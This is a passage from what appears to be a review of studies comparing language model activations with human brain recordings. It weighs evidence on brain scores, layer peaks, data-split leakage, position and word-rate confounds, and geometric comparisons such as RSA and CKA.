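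Since the correlations for prediction and generality don't differ significantly, they can't show which explanation is right. Antonello and Huth's other test avoids this problem by comparing layers of a single model. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, the last layer predicts the next word best, but layer 9 has the highest brain score. They fitted one regression on layer 9, another on layer 12 and a third on both. If some part of the brain represented predictions of the next word, adding layer 12 to layer 9 should have improved the regression there, but layer 12 explained no significant additional variance anywhere in the cortex.

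This counts against a simple version of the shared-goal explanation, in which brain activity resembles the model's predictions. Antonello and Huth acknowledge that the brain could still predict something more abstract than words. They say their results remove a source of support for predictive coding but are not evidence against it. They also doubt that the gains from adding upcoming words are evidence of prediction, because information the brain computes for another purpose may happen to help predict those words.

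If their explanation is right, a high brain score reflects how many generally useful features a model has, but is little evidence of which ones. The shared-goal explanation wouldn't identify the features either, because two systems can pursue the same goal with different features.

### Word meaning and syntax

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow down which information produces the match in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. They used fMRI recordings of ten people reading 627 sentences, but gave GPT2-XL altered versions of those sentences. For the original "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen", the model might receive the same words in reverse order, little more than the nouns ("it beekeeper's interest plants pollen"), only function words ("in every to that"), a paraphrase,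 or an unrelated sentence about mosquitoes. If an altered sentence still predicts the brain's response to the original, the score doesn't depend much on what the alteration removed.

Kauf and colleagues found that removing content words, such as nouns and verbs, lowered the brain-prediction score far more than scrambling word order or removing function words. This held whether they fitted the regression on intact or altered sentences.

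This shows that syntax contributes little to this score, not that GPT2-XL encodes little syntax. The role of word meaning is also less clear than it seems, because the alterations that lowered the score most also changed GPT2-XL's activations most and made the next words hardest for it to predict. Content words may therefore matter partly because they strongly affect the model's activations, and ridge regression relies more on large features.

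### Why middle layers predict best

Toneva and Wehbe found that middle layers predict the brain best when a model has more than 15 words of context, and most later studies have found the same. In Caucheteux and King's networks, the middle layers' average fMRI score was 0.031 higher than the input layer's and 0.011 higher than the output layer's. The usual explanation is that early layers mainly represent individual words, middle layers combine the words into a description of the text, and late layers specialise in producing a probability for each possible next token.

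Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used fMRI data to support this account of the model. They compared each layer's brain score with its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two. They estimated intrinsic dimension from 10,000 snippets of text in three OPT models from Meta and one Pythia model from the research group EleutherAI. The brain scores came from three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts.

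Intrinsic dimension and brain scores rose and fell together across the layers, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.96. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the brain score peaked at layer 17. From about that layer on, the next token also became much easier to predict from the activations. Cheng and Antonello concluded that language models first build an abstract description of the text and then use it to predict the next token, and that the brain data support this division.

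The brain data add less to this argument than they seem to. Cheng and Antonello measured both intrinsic dimension and next-token error from the models alone, and those curves would suggest two phases even without brain recordings. The correlations are also easy to obtain, because any two quantities that rise and then fall with depth will correlate strongly across a few dozen layers. Their evidence from training is stronger. In the Pythia model, the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension changed during training and settled at layer 13, where the brain score also peaked, so the peak can't simply result from a layer's position.

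Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended the comparison to six language models, three speech models and ECoG recordings. They found that intrinsic dimension tracks brain scores across layers much better than surprisal does. Surprisal is the negative log probability that a model gives the actual next word. In a joint analysis of the fMRI scores, surprisal had no effect once they accounted for intrinsic dimension.

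But a high intrinsic dimension doesn't produce a high brain score by itself. Cheng and colleagues gave words random features and increased their intrinsic dimension step by step. The fMRI score levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of trained models scored above 0.1 with a lower intrinsic dimension. They conclude that these layers have a high intrinsic dimension because they have learned rich features of language. They add that the measure doesn't reveal what those features are, a question that studies with sparse autoencoders address. The middle-layer peak is therefore compatible with a two-phase process but can't show which features a model builds in the first phase.

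### Larger models and longer training

If brain scores tracked language ability in general, they should keep rising as models improve. Hong, Wang and colleagues tested this with models of 82 million to 70 billion parameters in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (2026). They used regressions to predict ECoG recordings of epilepsy patients listening to a half-hour podcast, and tested each regression on a held-out continuous segment. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, then levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. Larger models also did better within the GPT-Neo family, whose members all learned from the same text, so differences in training text can't explain the trend.

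The largest models kept getting better at predicting the words of the podcast after their brain scores had stopped rising. Hong and colleagues suggest that these models have learned constructions that seldom occur in a text of 5,000 words. The improvement might instead come from features with no counterpart in the brain. The levelling off of brain scores is consistent with both explanations.

The layer that best predicted brain activity also varied with model size. Scores peaked about three-quarters of the way through the smallest GPT-Neo model, while most electrodes had their best match in the first quarter of the largest model's layers. Hong and colleagues infer that larger models need no more layers than smaller ones to build a rich description of the text, so they have more layers left for processing that is less like the brain's.

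AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, measured the brain scores of eight Pythia models at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens of training. They used five sets of brain recordings and held out whole stories or topics for testing. Brain scores barely changed during the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and peaked at around 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through training. After that they stayed level or fell.

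The correlation between brain scores and next-word prediction was strong only up to about 2 billion training tokens. After brain scores peaked, the models kept getting better at predicting words. This is hard to explain if better prediction by itself makes a model more brain-like.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared brain scores with two kinds of language ability. Formal competence is knowing the rules of a language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Functional competence is using language with world knowledge and reasoning. Brain scores tracked formal competence, which levelled off after about 4 billion training tokens, much more closely than functional competence, which kept improving. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how much better the model predicts activity in the left hemisphere than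 in the right. This asymmetry emerged between 5 and 13 billion training tokens, just as the model began to write well-formed prose, and did not track its scores in mathematics or common-sense reasoning.

These findings and those of Kauf and colleagues, who found that syntax contributes little to brain scores, could both be correct if brain scores depend mainly on word meanings. Models may learn the meanings of common words in the same early period as grammar, and a correlation over training can't show which information a regression uses. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't test word meaning separately. Their functional tests, such as answering science questions, require much more than knowing what words mean.

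Untrained Pythia models reached about half the brain score of trained ones, even when whole topics were held out. AlKhamissi and colleagues traced this mostly to the way networks combine information across words. Untrained networks that drew on several words scored higher than those that used only the last one. To show that a model has learned anything about language, researchers therefore need to compare it with an untrained copy, even if its brain score is well above chance.

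The studies disagree about whether larger models predict brain activity better. AlKhamissi and colleagues found no reliable effect of model size when every model contributed the same number of features. Hong and colleagues also equalised the number of features and still found that larger models did better, although all scores were lower than without this adjustment. One possible reason is that they chose the features differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 128 units that respond more strongly to sentences than to a control, while Hong and colleagues used the 50 directions along which the activations vary most. Hong and colleagues also tested models ten times as large.

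### Which models researchers have tested

Hong and colleagues published in September 2026, but the newest models they tested were from the Llama 2 family, released in 2023. Most of the other results come from BERT, GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, which are older or about the same age. Among more recent models with public weights, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, and Lepori and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B. Both are far smaller than the best open-weight models of late 2026, none of which appears in these studies. Researchers can't test commercial models with private weights this way, because an encoding model needs a model's activations.

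These findings may not apply to current systems. Hong and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained on human feedback, whereas people mostly use models that have had extensive further training. AlKhamissi told the magazine Foom that models' similarity to the brain was probably still increasing, but added, "We're not 100% sure about it." The evidence on different languages is also limited because most of these studies used English, although *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that the match is robust across languages.

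### What the scores support at face value

Taken at face value, these results support the claim that information is present in a model's activations. Regressions fitted on one text predict brain responses to another, and they predict better with trained models than with untrained ones. Some of the information that varies with brain activity must therefore be readable from the activations, and training must make more of it readable. The results of Kauf and colleagues suggest that much of this information concerns the meanings of content words, but none of these studies isolates an individual feature.

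The results do not show that models and brains have the same features. Antonello and Huth point out that the features of a model trained to translate English into German predict brain activity reasonably well in English speakers who aren't fluent in German. We would expect this if the prediction score depends on the model having a broad range of linguistic information, whichever features carry it.

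Most of these studies also don't test whether the model uses the information, because they never change a model and observe its output. Toneva and Wehbe did this by altering BERT's attention, but they changed a whole layer at once, so they couldn't link any change in the output to a particular feature. Their alterations made the early layers more similar to brain activity, but BERT got better at some kinds of sentences and worse at others.

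## How much of the match comes from timing, position and word rate

Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to what the person is reading. Brain activity also varies with the length of a sentence and its place in a passage. A language model's activations contain information about timing, sentence length and position too, so a regression may reach a good brain score without using anything specific to language.

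In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the score arises this way. They reanalysed the three sets of recordings from which Schrimpf and colleagues had concluded that models better at predicting words are also better at predicting brain activity. The Pereira data are fMRI scans of ten people reading short passages, one sentence every eight seconds. The Fedorenko data are ECoG recordings from five patients who read 52 eight-word sentences, one word at a time. The Blank data are fMRI scans, taken every two seconds, of five people listening to eight stories.

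### How shuffled splits leak information

Testing an encoding model on held-out samples works only if those samples are really new. Contiguous splits hold out whole passages, sentences or stories. Shuffled splits, which Schrimpf and colleagues used, hold out samples scattered among the training samples, so a test sentence may come from the same passage as several training sentences.

Suppose a reader gets tired, and activity in one voxel is slightly low throughout a four-sentence passage. If the first, third and fourth sentences are in the training set, the regression can associate that passage with low activity and correctly predict low activity for the second. This requires only a feature whose values are similar within a passage and different across passages. GPT2-XL has such features because the sentences of a passage share a topic and the researchers feed the model each sentence together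 with the ones before it.

To test how well this alone can predict brain activity, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no information about words, called the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). It has one column per sample and records only which samples are close together in the same passage, sentence or story. For the second sentence of a four-sentence passage, the four columns belonging to that passage might contain 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and every other column would contain 0. With contiguous splits, OASM can't predict anything, because the columns for a held-out passage are zero in all the training samples and the regression can't learn weights for them.

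With shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three sets of recordings. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the Pereira recordings, over 50% in the Fedorenko recordings and nearly 100% in the Blank recordings. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier paper on the same data, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, that OASM's R² on the Blank recordings was about 104 times that of GPT2-XL. They suggest that the problem is milder in the Fedorenko recordings because ECoG signals change faster than the blood response, so neighbouring samples are less alike.

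Sentences in a passage are about the same thing, so some of the brain activity that OASM predicts must be a response to their content rather than drift or fatigue. Shuffled splits make it impossible to separate the two. With these splits, OASM scores as well as GPT2-XL despite having no linguistic features, so such a score isn't evidence that a model contains linguistic information. When Hadidi and colleagues switched to contiguous splits, OASM's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero, so the model does hold some information that carries over to new text.

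### Rankings of layers and models

Studies of these recordings usually report only the score of a model's best layer. In the Pereira recordings, the choice of split almost reverses the ranking of GPT2-XL's 48 layers. Early and late layers predict best and intermediate layers worst with shuffled splits, but intermediate layers predict best with contiguous splits. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.60 when Hadidi and colleagues represented each sentence by its last token, −0.86 when they averaged over its tokens and −0.85 when they summed them.

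The two rankings differ because a shuffled split gives higher scores to layers that keep passages apart, while a contiguous split gives higher scores to layers whose information about one passage helps with another. A researcher who used shuffled splits to decide where in GPT2-XL to look for brain-like features would have started at the wrong end of the network, or at both ends.

Contiguous splits restore the middle-layer peak that most other studies report, but only in the Pereira recordings. The best layers were early-middle ones in the Fedorenko recordings and early ones in the Blank recordings. The peak's position therefore depends on the recordings as well as the model, so it is weak evidence on its own about where in a model any particular kind of feature is found.

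Comparisons between models are just as sensitive to method. Schrimpf and colleagues found that models like GPT-2, which read only left to right, predicted brain activity better than models like BERT, which also use later words. Hadidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with contiguous splits. When they represented each sentence in the Pereira recordings by its last token, the left-to-right models did significantly better in 51% of pairings. When they averaged or summed over all the tokens instead, that figure fell below 10%. The apparent advantage therefore came largely from how the researchers condensed each sentence into one vector.

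The correlation between next-word prediction and brain score also lost significance when the comparison left out two sets of static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. These embeddings predict both words and brain activity poorly, so including them is enough to produce a correlation. Among the 34 models that take context into account, better word prediction was not significantly correlated with a higher brain score in any of the three sets of recordings.

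### Splitting the score between two explanations

Holding out whole passages means a regression is tested only on passages it wasn't fitted to, but the regression can still use patterns that recur in every passage, such as a rise in activity with each successive sentence. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from position and word rate. For the Pereira recordings, this baseline uses each sentence's place in its passage and the number of words in the sentence.

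To measure how much of a model's score such a baseline explains, researchers use variance partitioning. They fit one regression on the baseline, another on the model and a third on both together, then compare the scores. Feghhi and colleagues report figures for the larger of the two Pereira experiments, which has 384 sentences. Sentence length and position explained 1.47% of the variance in brain activity, GPT2-XL explained 3.15%, and the two together explained 3.40%. This gives

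- 3.40 − 1.47 = 1.93 points that only GPT2-XL explains
- 3.40 − 3.15 = 0.25 points that only length and position explain
- 3.15 − 1.93 = 1.22 points that either can explain.

Length and position account for 1.22 of GPT2-XL's 3.15 points, or 39% of its score. In the smaller experiment, with 243 sentences, they account for 61%. When Feghhi and colleagues added static word embeddings to the baseline, the shares rose to 81% and 90%.

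This subtraction can underestimate the model's own contribution. Extra features can make predictions of new data worse, because the regression also fits their weights to noise, so the combined regression may score lower than one of its parts. Feghhi and colleagues corrected for this by keeping the best-scoring combination of features for each voxel. They also gave each set of features its own penalty on large weights, since a penalty strong enough for GPT2-XL's 1,600 numbers could suppress the weights on the few numbers for length and position. Even so, a few hundred sentences are very little data for fitting 1,600 weights, and both papers acknowledge that this may put GPT2-XL at a disadvantage.

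### What position and word rate explain

Hadidi and colleagues applied the method with contiguous splits to all three sets of recordings. For the Pereira recordings, they added GloVe, a widely used set of static word embeddings, to the baseline of position and word rate. They left GloVe out for the other two sets because it didn't improve the baseline.

| Recordings | Baseline | Share of trained GPT2-XL's score explained | Where GPT2-XL added significantly to the baseline |
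|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | Sentence's place in the passage, number of words, GloVe | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko | Word's place in the sentence | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank | Time since the story began, number of words per scan | nearly 100% | none of 60 brain regions |

Three other models gave similar results, including a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. The figure for the Blank recordings means little because there was hardly any score to explain. Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL didn't predict any region there significantly better than a constant would. In the Pereira recordings, GPT2-XL scored significantly higher than the whole baseline with two of the three ways of combining tokens.

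Position and word rate alone explained more than 98% of untrained GPT2-XL's score for predicting brain activity in each set of recordings, and adding the untrained model did not improve the predictions anywhere.

Even a random network encodes the length of a sentence, which Feghhi and colleagues trace to a nonlinear step in the first layer. This step turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a positive average, so every token's vector contains a similar positive component. When researchers sum the vectors over a sentence, this component grows with the number of tokens. GPT2-XL also adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's position in the text. Even if these vectors are random, sentences at the same place in different passages receive similar ones.

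On these recordings, the high scores of untrained models show only that the transformer design preserves information about length and position. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken the scores as a sign that the design itself is brain-like. Length and position may also explain why, among the untrained networks that AlKhamissi and colleagues compared, those that drew on several words scored higher, since such networks can also encode the number of words.

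These results limit what can be inferred about the model from a brain score. GPT2-XL does encode length and position, so the information is still present in its activations, but a counter or a word list could supply most of the information behind its score on these recordings. The model may well have much richer features that these recordings are too small or too uniform to reveal.

A feature can be relevant to language even if word position predicts it. In the larger Pereira experiment, the passages tend to present information in a similar order. Many of the Fedorenko sentences have a similar structure, and activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as readers build up the meaning of a sentence. A regression on word position would capture this rise. The part of the score that GPT2-XL shares with the baseline could therefore come from tracking position, representing meaning or both,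 and variance partitioning can't distinguish between these possibilities.

This ambiguity also weakens the conclusion of Kauf and colleagues, who used the Pereira recordings to argue that the match depends much more on word meaning than on syntax. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate account for about 55% of the brain activity that GloVe, which captures word meaning, predicts in these recordings. To isolate syntax, they averaged GPT2-XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same structure but different content words. Position and word rate accounted for over 80% of what these averages predict. Because position and word rate overlap so heavily with both meaning and syntax, Hadidi and colleagues consider the dataset unsuitable for deciding which of the two matters more.

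### Which findings survive

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three sets of recordings. Seven of the studies they reviewed used shuffled splits on those recordings, and only Kauf and colleagues clearly said so. Among 28 studies of other recordings, they found one that used shuffled splits.

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, reviewed an earlier version of the paper and has worked on several of the studies that used contiguous splits. Nastase accepts that shuffled splits undermine core results of Schrimpf and colleagues, but worries that readers will dismiss encoding models altogether. Nastase cites larger studies that avoided shuffled splits and still found the contested correlation between word prediction and brain scores, including one by Caucheteux and King and one by Antonello and Huth, in which each participant listened to five hours of stories.

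Nastase also suspects that the recordings favour the simple baselines. The passages and sentences are short and artificial, which gives a language model little context. The analysis also covers only voxels that respond more to sentences than to made-up words. Such voxels may be almost equally active for every sentence, whereas an encoding model needs activity that differs between sentences. In the published version, Hadidi and colleagues list the choice of voxels as a limitation and describe the evidence from other recordings as mixed but leaning towards a correlation.

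The correlation probably does exist in longer and more natural recordings, although it still doesn't show that the brain predicts words, for the reasons Antonello and Huth gave. Models that use context also still match brain activity better than static embeddings do, even in the three reanalysed datasets. But GPT2-XL reached the noise ceiling only with shuffled splits, under which OASM does equally well, and left-to-right transformers no longer stand out in a fairer test.

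Confounds may still affect the larger studies. According to Nastase, many fMRI studies since 2016 have controlled for word rate. Controls for position are less common. Hadidi and colleagues credit Antonello, Vaidya and Huth with first noticing the position problem, in a study that found position signals in the first 100 seconds of stories and excluded those scans from the test. A score from a long story with contiguous splits is much better evidence than the original Pereira scores, but it may still partly reflect position if the study didn't control for it.

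### Stricter tests

Two studies from 2026 compare language models with brain activity using many more controls. The first, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), introduces L-PACT, a procedure with four tests. First, a model's features must predict brain activity better than simple baselines and every one of a set of strong controls. Second, the pattern of the model's match across electrodes or sensors must resemble the brain's own pattern, a requirement Jia calls relational. Third, removing a particular kind of information from the features, such as surprisal, must selectively reduce the score. Fourth, the match must be large relative to how reliably brain recordings match each other. A comparison succeeds only if it passes all four tests and the result recurs across participants and recording sessions.

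The controls include random numbers that vary as smoothly over time as the model's features, and copies of those features shifted in time relative to the recordings. Jia applied the four tests to 146 combinations of model, dataset, brain area and type of information, and none of the combinations passed any of the tests.

The 146 combinations behind this negative result are far from independent, because 134 of them use MEG-MASC, a set of MEG recordings of people listening to stories. The models were also small, from DistilGPT-2 to a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and predicted almost nothing even before any controls. On MEG-MASC, the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity was −0.0001 in the part of the study that removed information from the features. When a model's score is zero before any control, failing the controls is weak evidence about whether a good score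 would survive them.

The scores may be low partly because of how Jia processed the data. Hong and colleagues obtained scores clearly above zero from ECoG recordings of people listening to a podcast, using models of similar size and larger. L-PACT also includes podcast recordings, but its models scored close to zero on those too.

The companion study, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026), covers eight models and the same three datasets, so it isn't an independent check. It reports gains over low-level baselines in 5,819 of 11,232 comparisons (52%) and describes them as "widespread", but we would expect gains in about half if the models added nothing and the differences were pure noise. Averaged over participants, the gain was negative in two datasets and slightly positive in the third, and none of these averages could be distinguished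 from zero.

Of the 432 combinations, 67 met a stricter criterion that also required the model to beat matched controls. These successes are hard to interpret because they rarely recur across participants. Among the successful combinations, the median share of participants with a positive average was 5% in Brain Treebank, a set of recordings from electrodes inside the brain, and 12.5% in the podcast recordings. The successes were spread over the models' input, middle and final layers, with no sign of the usual middle-layer peak.

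### Whether L-PACT's rule is too strict

Requiring several conditions at once is reasonable for a strong claim. A good prediction score isn't enough to show that a model shares the brain's organisation if the pattern across electrodes looks nothing like the brain's. The difficulty is how Jia set the individual tests.

Each model has to beat the best of up to eight controls. If all eight had the same true score and their measured scores had independent errors, the highest measured score would be, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations above the true score by chance. A model with a smaller real advantage would usually fail. When Jia instead compared the models with the average of the three best controls, 25 of 414 comparisons passed the prediction test, up from none. No combination passed all four tests under either rule.

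Some controls also keep most of what a brain score might legitimately depend on. One uses the text's words in scrambled order. If the brain's response depends mainly on what the words mean, this control should predict it nearly as well as the real features do. If the real features failed to beat it, that would show that word order didn't matter to the score, but the model's information about word meaning could still be real.

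The four failures aren't separate findings, because any combination that failed the prediction test also had to fail the test that removes information, whatever happened when Jia removed it. Despite the word "causal" in L-PACT's full name, passing the removal test wouldn't show that a model uses a feature, because Jia removed the information from the regression's input and measured the effect on the prediction of brain activity, not on the model's output.

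To check whether the relational test is too strict for anything to pass, Jia replaced the model with a brain recording and compared its pattern with that of another recording. The brain recording passed on all nine summary measures in Brain Treebank, where the two recordings came from different runs, but on none in the podcast data, where they came from different people.

This contrast plausibly arises because two patients' electrodes seldom cover the same tissue, so their patterns may differ even if their brains process language in the same way. A model resembles a second recording of the same person even less than another person does. If one human brain fails to match another, a model's failure to match the same recordings isn't evidence that it is unlike a brain.

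L-PACT's relational results for models all come from MEG-MASC, for which the first study had no such brain-to-brain check. In the companion study, Jia ran one and found that, in 96% of comparisons, patterns from different people matched better than a control with the sensors in random order. The relational test can therefore detect a match in MEG-MASC, which makes the models' failure there more informative than it would be in the podcast recordings.

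Still, the test was easier for predictions from another person's brain activity, which only had to outperform a random ordering of the sensors, while predictions from the models had to outperform the best of several controls, some of which preserved much of the models' own information. MEG sensors also sit in roughly the same places around everyone's head, and neighbouring sensors pick up overlapping signals, so two people's patterns may agree for reasons unrelated to language. To find out whether the test is too strict for models, researchers would have to apply the same controls when predicting one person's brain activity from another's.

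## Studies that compare the geometry of models and brains

The representational geometry of a system is the pattern of distances between its responses to different stimuli. A model and a brain region have similar geometries if, for example, both respond more similarly to "monkey" and "baboon" than to "monkey" and "copyright". RSA and CKA compare these distances directly. Some researchers instead infer a shared geometry when an encoding model predicts brain responses to words it was not trained on. This is a looser test, because the encoding model's regression can stretch the language model's space to fit the brain's.

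### Predicting responses to new words

Repeated words can raise an ordinary brain score. GPT-2's vectors for "monkey" are similar in most contexts, so if a story mentions monkeys 50 times, a regression can learn the average brain response to "monkey" from some of the mentions and use it to predict the rest. Splitting the story into contiguous training and test passages doesn't prevent this, because the same word can occur in both. Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024) ruled this effect out in *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* by using each word only once.

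They recorded three epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast, using 81 electrodes over the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area in the frontal lobe. For each of 1,100 different words, they picked one occurrence at random and averaged the activity at each electrode over 200 milliseconds to get a brain vector for the word. The model's vector came from GPT-2's last layer, with only the text before the word as input, and they reduced it from 1,600 numbers to 50 principal components. They fitted a linear regression on 990 words, used it to predict the brain vectors of the other 110, and repeated this for ten contiguous stretches of the podcast. They call the test zero-shot because the fitting data include none of the test words.

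The predicted vectors correlated significantly with the recorded ones in all three patients, most strongly about 200 milliseconds after the word began. When the researchers paired the test words with the wrong GPT-2 vectors, the correlation fell to about zero. They also found no significant correlation in the neighbouring precentral gyrus, which mainly controls movement.

A regression could still succeed on "monkey" by predicting the brain's response to the most similar training word, such as "baboon". To test this, Goldstein and colleagues replaced each test word's GPT-2 vector with the most similar vector from the training set. The predictions became significantly worse, so the regression must have used information specific to the test word in its context. GloVe's static vectors gave weaker predictions to begin with, and the same replacement made no significant difference.

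The result was similar for 75 hand-made features of each word, such as its part of speech, prefixes and suffixes. These features don't include how long the word takes to say or how predictable it is, so those properties may account for part of GPT-2's advantage. More powerful models don't always match the brain better than GloVe does. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) applied RSA to brain responses to concepts, and in one comparison GloVe matched the language network better than any of the more powerful text-only models did.

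Goldstein and colleagues also reversed the procedure by training a neural network to predict GPT-2's vector from brain activity. With the three patients' data combined, the network ranked a correct match above an incorrect one about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. In the precentral gyrus, the figure never exceeded 55%.

Unlike an ordinary brain score, the zero-shot test shows that the relationship between GPT-2's vectors and brain activity extends to new words, so the regression isn't just a lookup table of average responses.

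It's less clear that the test shows a shared geometry. Goldstein and colleagues argue that the regression could only have succeeded if the geometry was shared, because it only reweights features and can't reshape the space. But reweighting changes distances, which is why models P and R in the earlier example could predict the same voxel perfectly despite having different geometries.

A linear regression preserves some relations between words' vectors, but not necessarily the distances between them. For example, if GPT-2's vector for one word lies halfway between its vectors for two others, the predicted brain vector will also lie halfway between the other two predictions. The zero-shot result is evidence that brain activity follows such relations to some extent, but two words that are far apart in GPT-2 may still be close together in the brain. The study also reduced GPT-2's vectors to the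 50 components along which they vary most, so the result provides little evidence about features that account for less of the variation. Goldstein and colleagues describe the two geometries as similar but "certainly not identical".

### A match with the visual cortex

In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) compared distances directly, in brain areas outside the language areas. They used fMRI recordings of eight people, each looking at thousands of photographs. Each photograph had five captions written by other people, which the people in the scanner never saw. The researchers gave the captions to MPNet, a language model with extra training to represent the meaning of whole sentences, and averaged its vectors for the five captions of each photograph.

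The distances between these vectors correlated with the distances between brain responses across much of the higher-level visual cortex. An encoding model based on the same vectors worked in similar areas and made sensible predictions for new sentences. For example, it predicted that sentences about people would produce more activity in areas that respond to faces and bodies than sentences about landscapes or streets would.

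Doerig and colleagues then tested how much of each caption the match depended on. Whole captions matched the brain better than lists of the objects in the photograph, better than the captions' verbs alone, and, except in the early visual cortex, better than the nouns alone. Averaging MPNet's vectors for words processed separately also gave a worse match, so the match depends partly on the model combining the words of a caption.

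Scrambling the word order of the captions, however, barely changed their MPNet vectors. The scrambled and original vectors had an average correlation of 0.91 and matched brain activity about equally well. The match is therefore no evidence that MPNet has features for who is doing what to whom. Simple captions are also a poor test of such features, because words like "car", "driving", "dirt" and "road" suggest much the same scene in any order.

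When a model matches the visual cortex rather than the language network, a shared way of processing sentences is an unlikely explanation, because the visual cortex analyses what people see. Doerig and colleagues can't rule out, though, that participants silently described the photographs to themselves. More plausibly, the model and the visual cortex both separate scenes by their content, such as people, food or places. If so, the match supports the claim that the model's vectors contain information about this content.

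But the match may be due largely to the people who wrote the captions. They had looked at the photographs, so their captions already reflect distinctions that human vision makes, and the model only has to preserve them. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgements of images and of captions share a structure, which closely matches activity in high-level visual areas. MPNet's extra training also taught it to give similar vectors to different captions of the same scene, and the training data included captions from the collection that supplied the photographs. So this match doesn't show that learning to predict words is enough to produce such a geometry.

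Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, separated the effect of the captions from that of the language model. They had five vision-language models write new captions for 906 of the same photographs, then gave the old and new captions to five models trained only on text. The two models with extra training on the meaning of whole texts predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, which had learned to predict the next word.

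The original human captions predicted brain activity worst. With the same language model, the estimated correlation between predicted and recorded activity in areas that respond to places was 0.32 for the original captions and 0.36 for the longest and most detailed new ones. A more detailed description of the scene can therefore raise the score without any change in the model.

The visual cortex also contains information that the caption vectors lack. Doerig and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to produce MPNet's caption vectors from photographs. The networks' activations matched brain activity better than the MPNet vectors did, probably because the activations kept visual details that the captions leave out.

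### Changing the measure and the training data

Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether the match in language areas depends on the choice of score or on the large number of voxels in a scan. The study used the 243-sentence part of the Pereira data, recorded from six people. Parra computed ordinary brain scores, then reduced each person's fMRI data to 50 principal components, which kept 75–80% of the variance. The reduction made no reliable difference to the scores of intact models, so the match is not an artefact of the number of voxels.

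The other measures add less evidence. The final layers of OPT-2.7B, the model with the highest brain score, reached a CKA of about 0.61 to 0.87 across the six participants. But Parra notes that CKA could be predicted from the brain scores, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Parra also used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of distances without being told which sentence in one system corresponds to which in the other. It is the lowest value of

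Σ (d(i, k) − d′(j, l))² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ

where d(i, k) is the distance between sentences i and k in the model, d′(j, l) is the distance between sentences j and l in the brain, and Tᵢⱼ is how strongly the method matches sentence i in the model with sentence j in the brain. The sum runs over all combinations of sentences, and the method chooses T to make it as small as possible.

The method may therefore match a sentence about bees in the model with one about bridges in the brain, if that makes the distances between sentences agree. Parra reports that the distance between model and brain fell steadily towards the later layers, but doesn't report how often the method paired each sentence with itself. The result shows that the overall shape of the model's responses becomes more like that of the brain's in later layers, but not that the same sentences occupy the same places in both.

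Parra tested whether the match is specific to human language by scoring three transformers that had learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Their brain scores were at most 0.03, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23. So how well a trained transformer matches the brain depends on what it has learned.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning a language, though. A protein model's vocabulary consists mainly of letters that stand for amino acids, so the model can't process English sentences as sequences of words, and that alone may explain its low score. An untrained language model with an ordinary vocabulary would be a fairer control. Hadidi and colleagues found that such a model scores well on the Pereira data because it encodes sentence length and position.

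The same problem affects Parra's last test, which removed the word-position information from the language models' input. Brain scores fell by up to 0.4, and CKA with the brain also fell. Parra concludes that the match depends on sentence structure. But word positions also indicate sentence length, so removing them takes away an easy way to predict brain activity and disrupts everything the later layers compute. Parra also doesn't specify whether the test sets held out whole passages. The match holds under a different measure, but these tests don't show that it would hold after controlling for length and position.

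### Which dimensions carry a match

Two systems can have similar distances overall and still differ in the properties that produce those distances. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to compare these properties one by one. The human data are 4.7 million choices in which people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model data are activations from VGG-16, a network trained to classify images. The study didn't use brain recordings or a language model.

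The researchers simulated the same task for the network by finding which two of the three images had the most similar activations and treating the third as the odd one out. They then used each system's choices to compute a vector for every object, with 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

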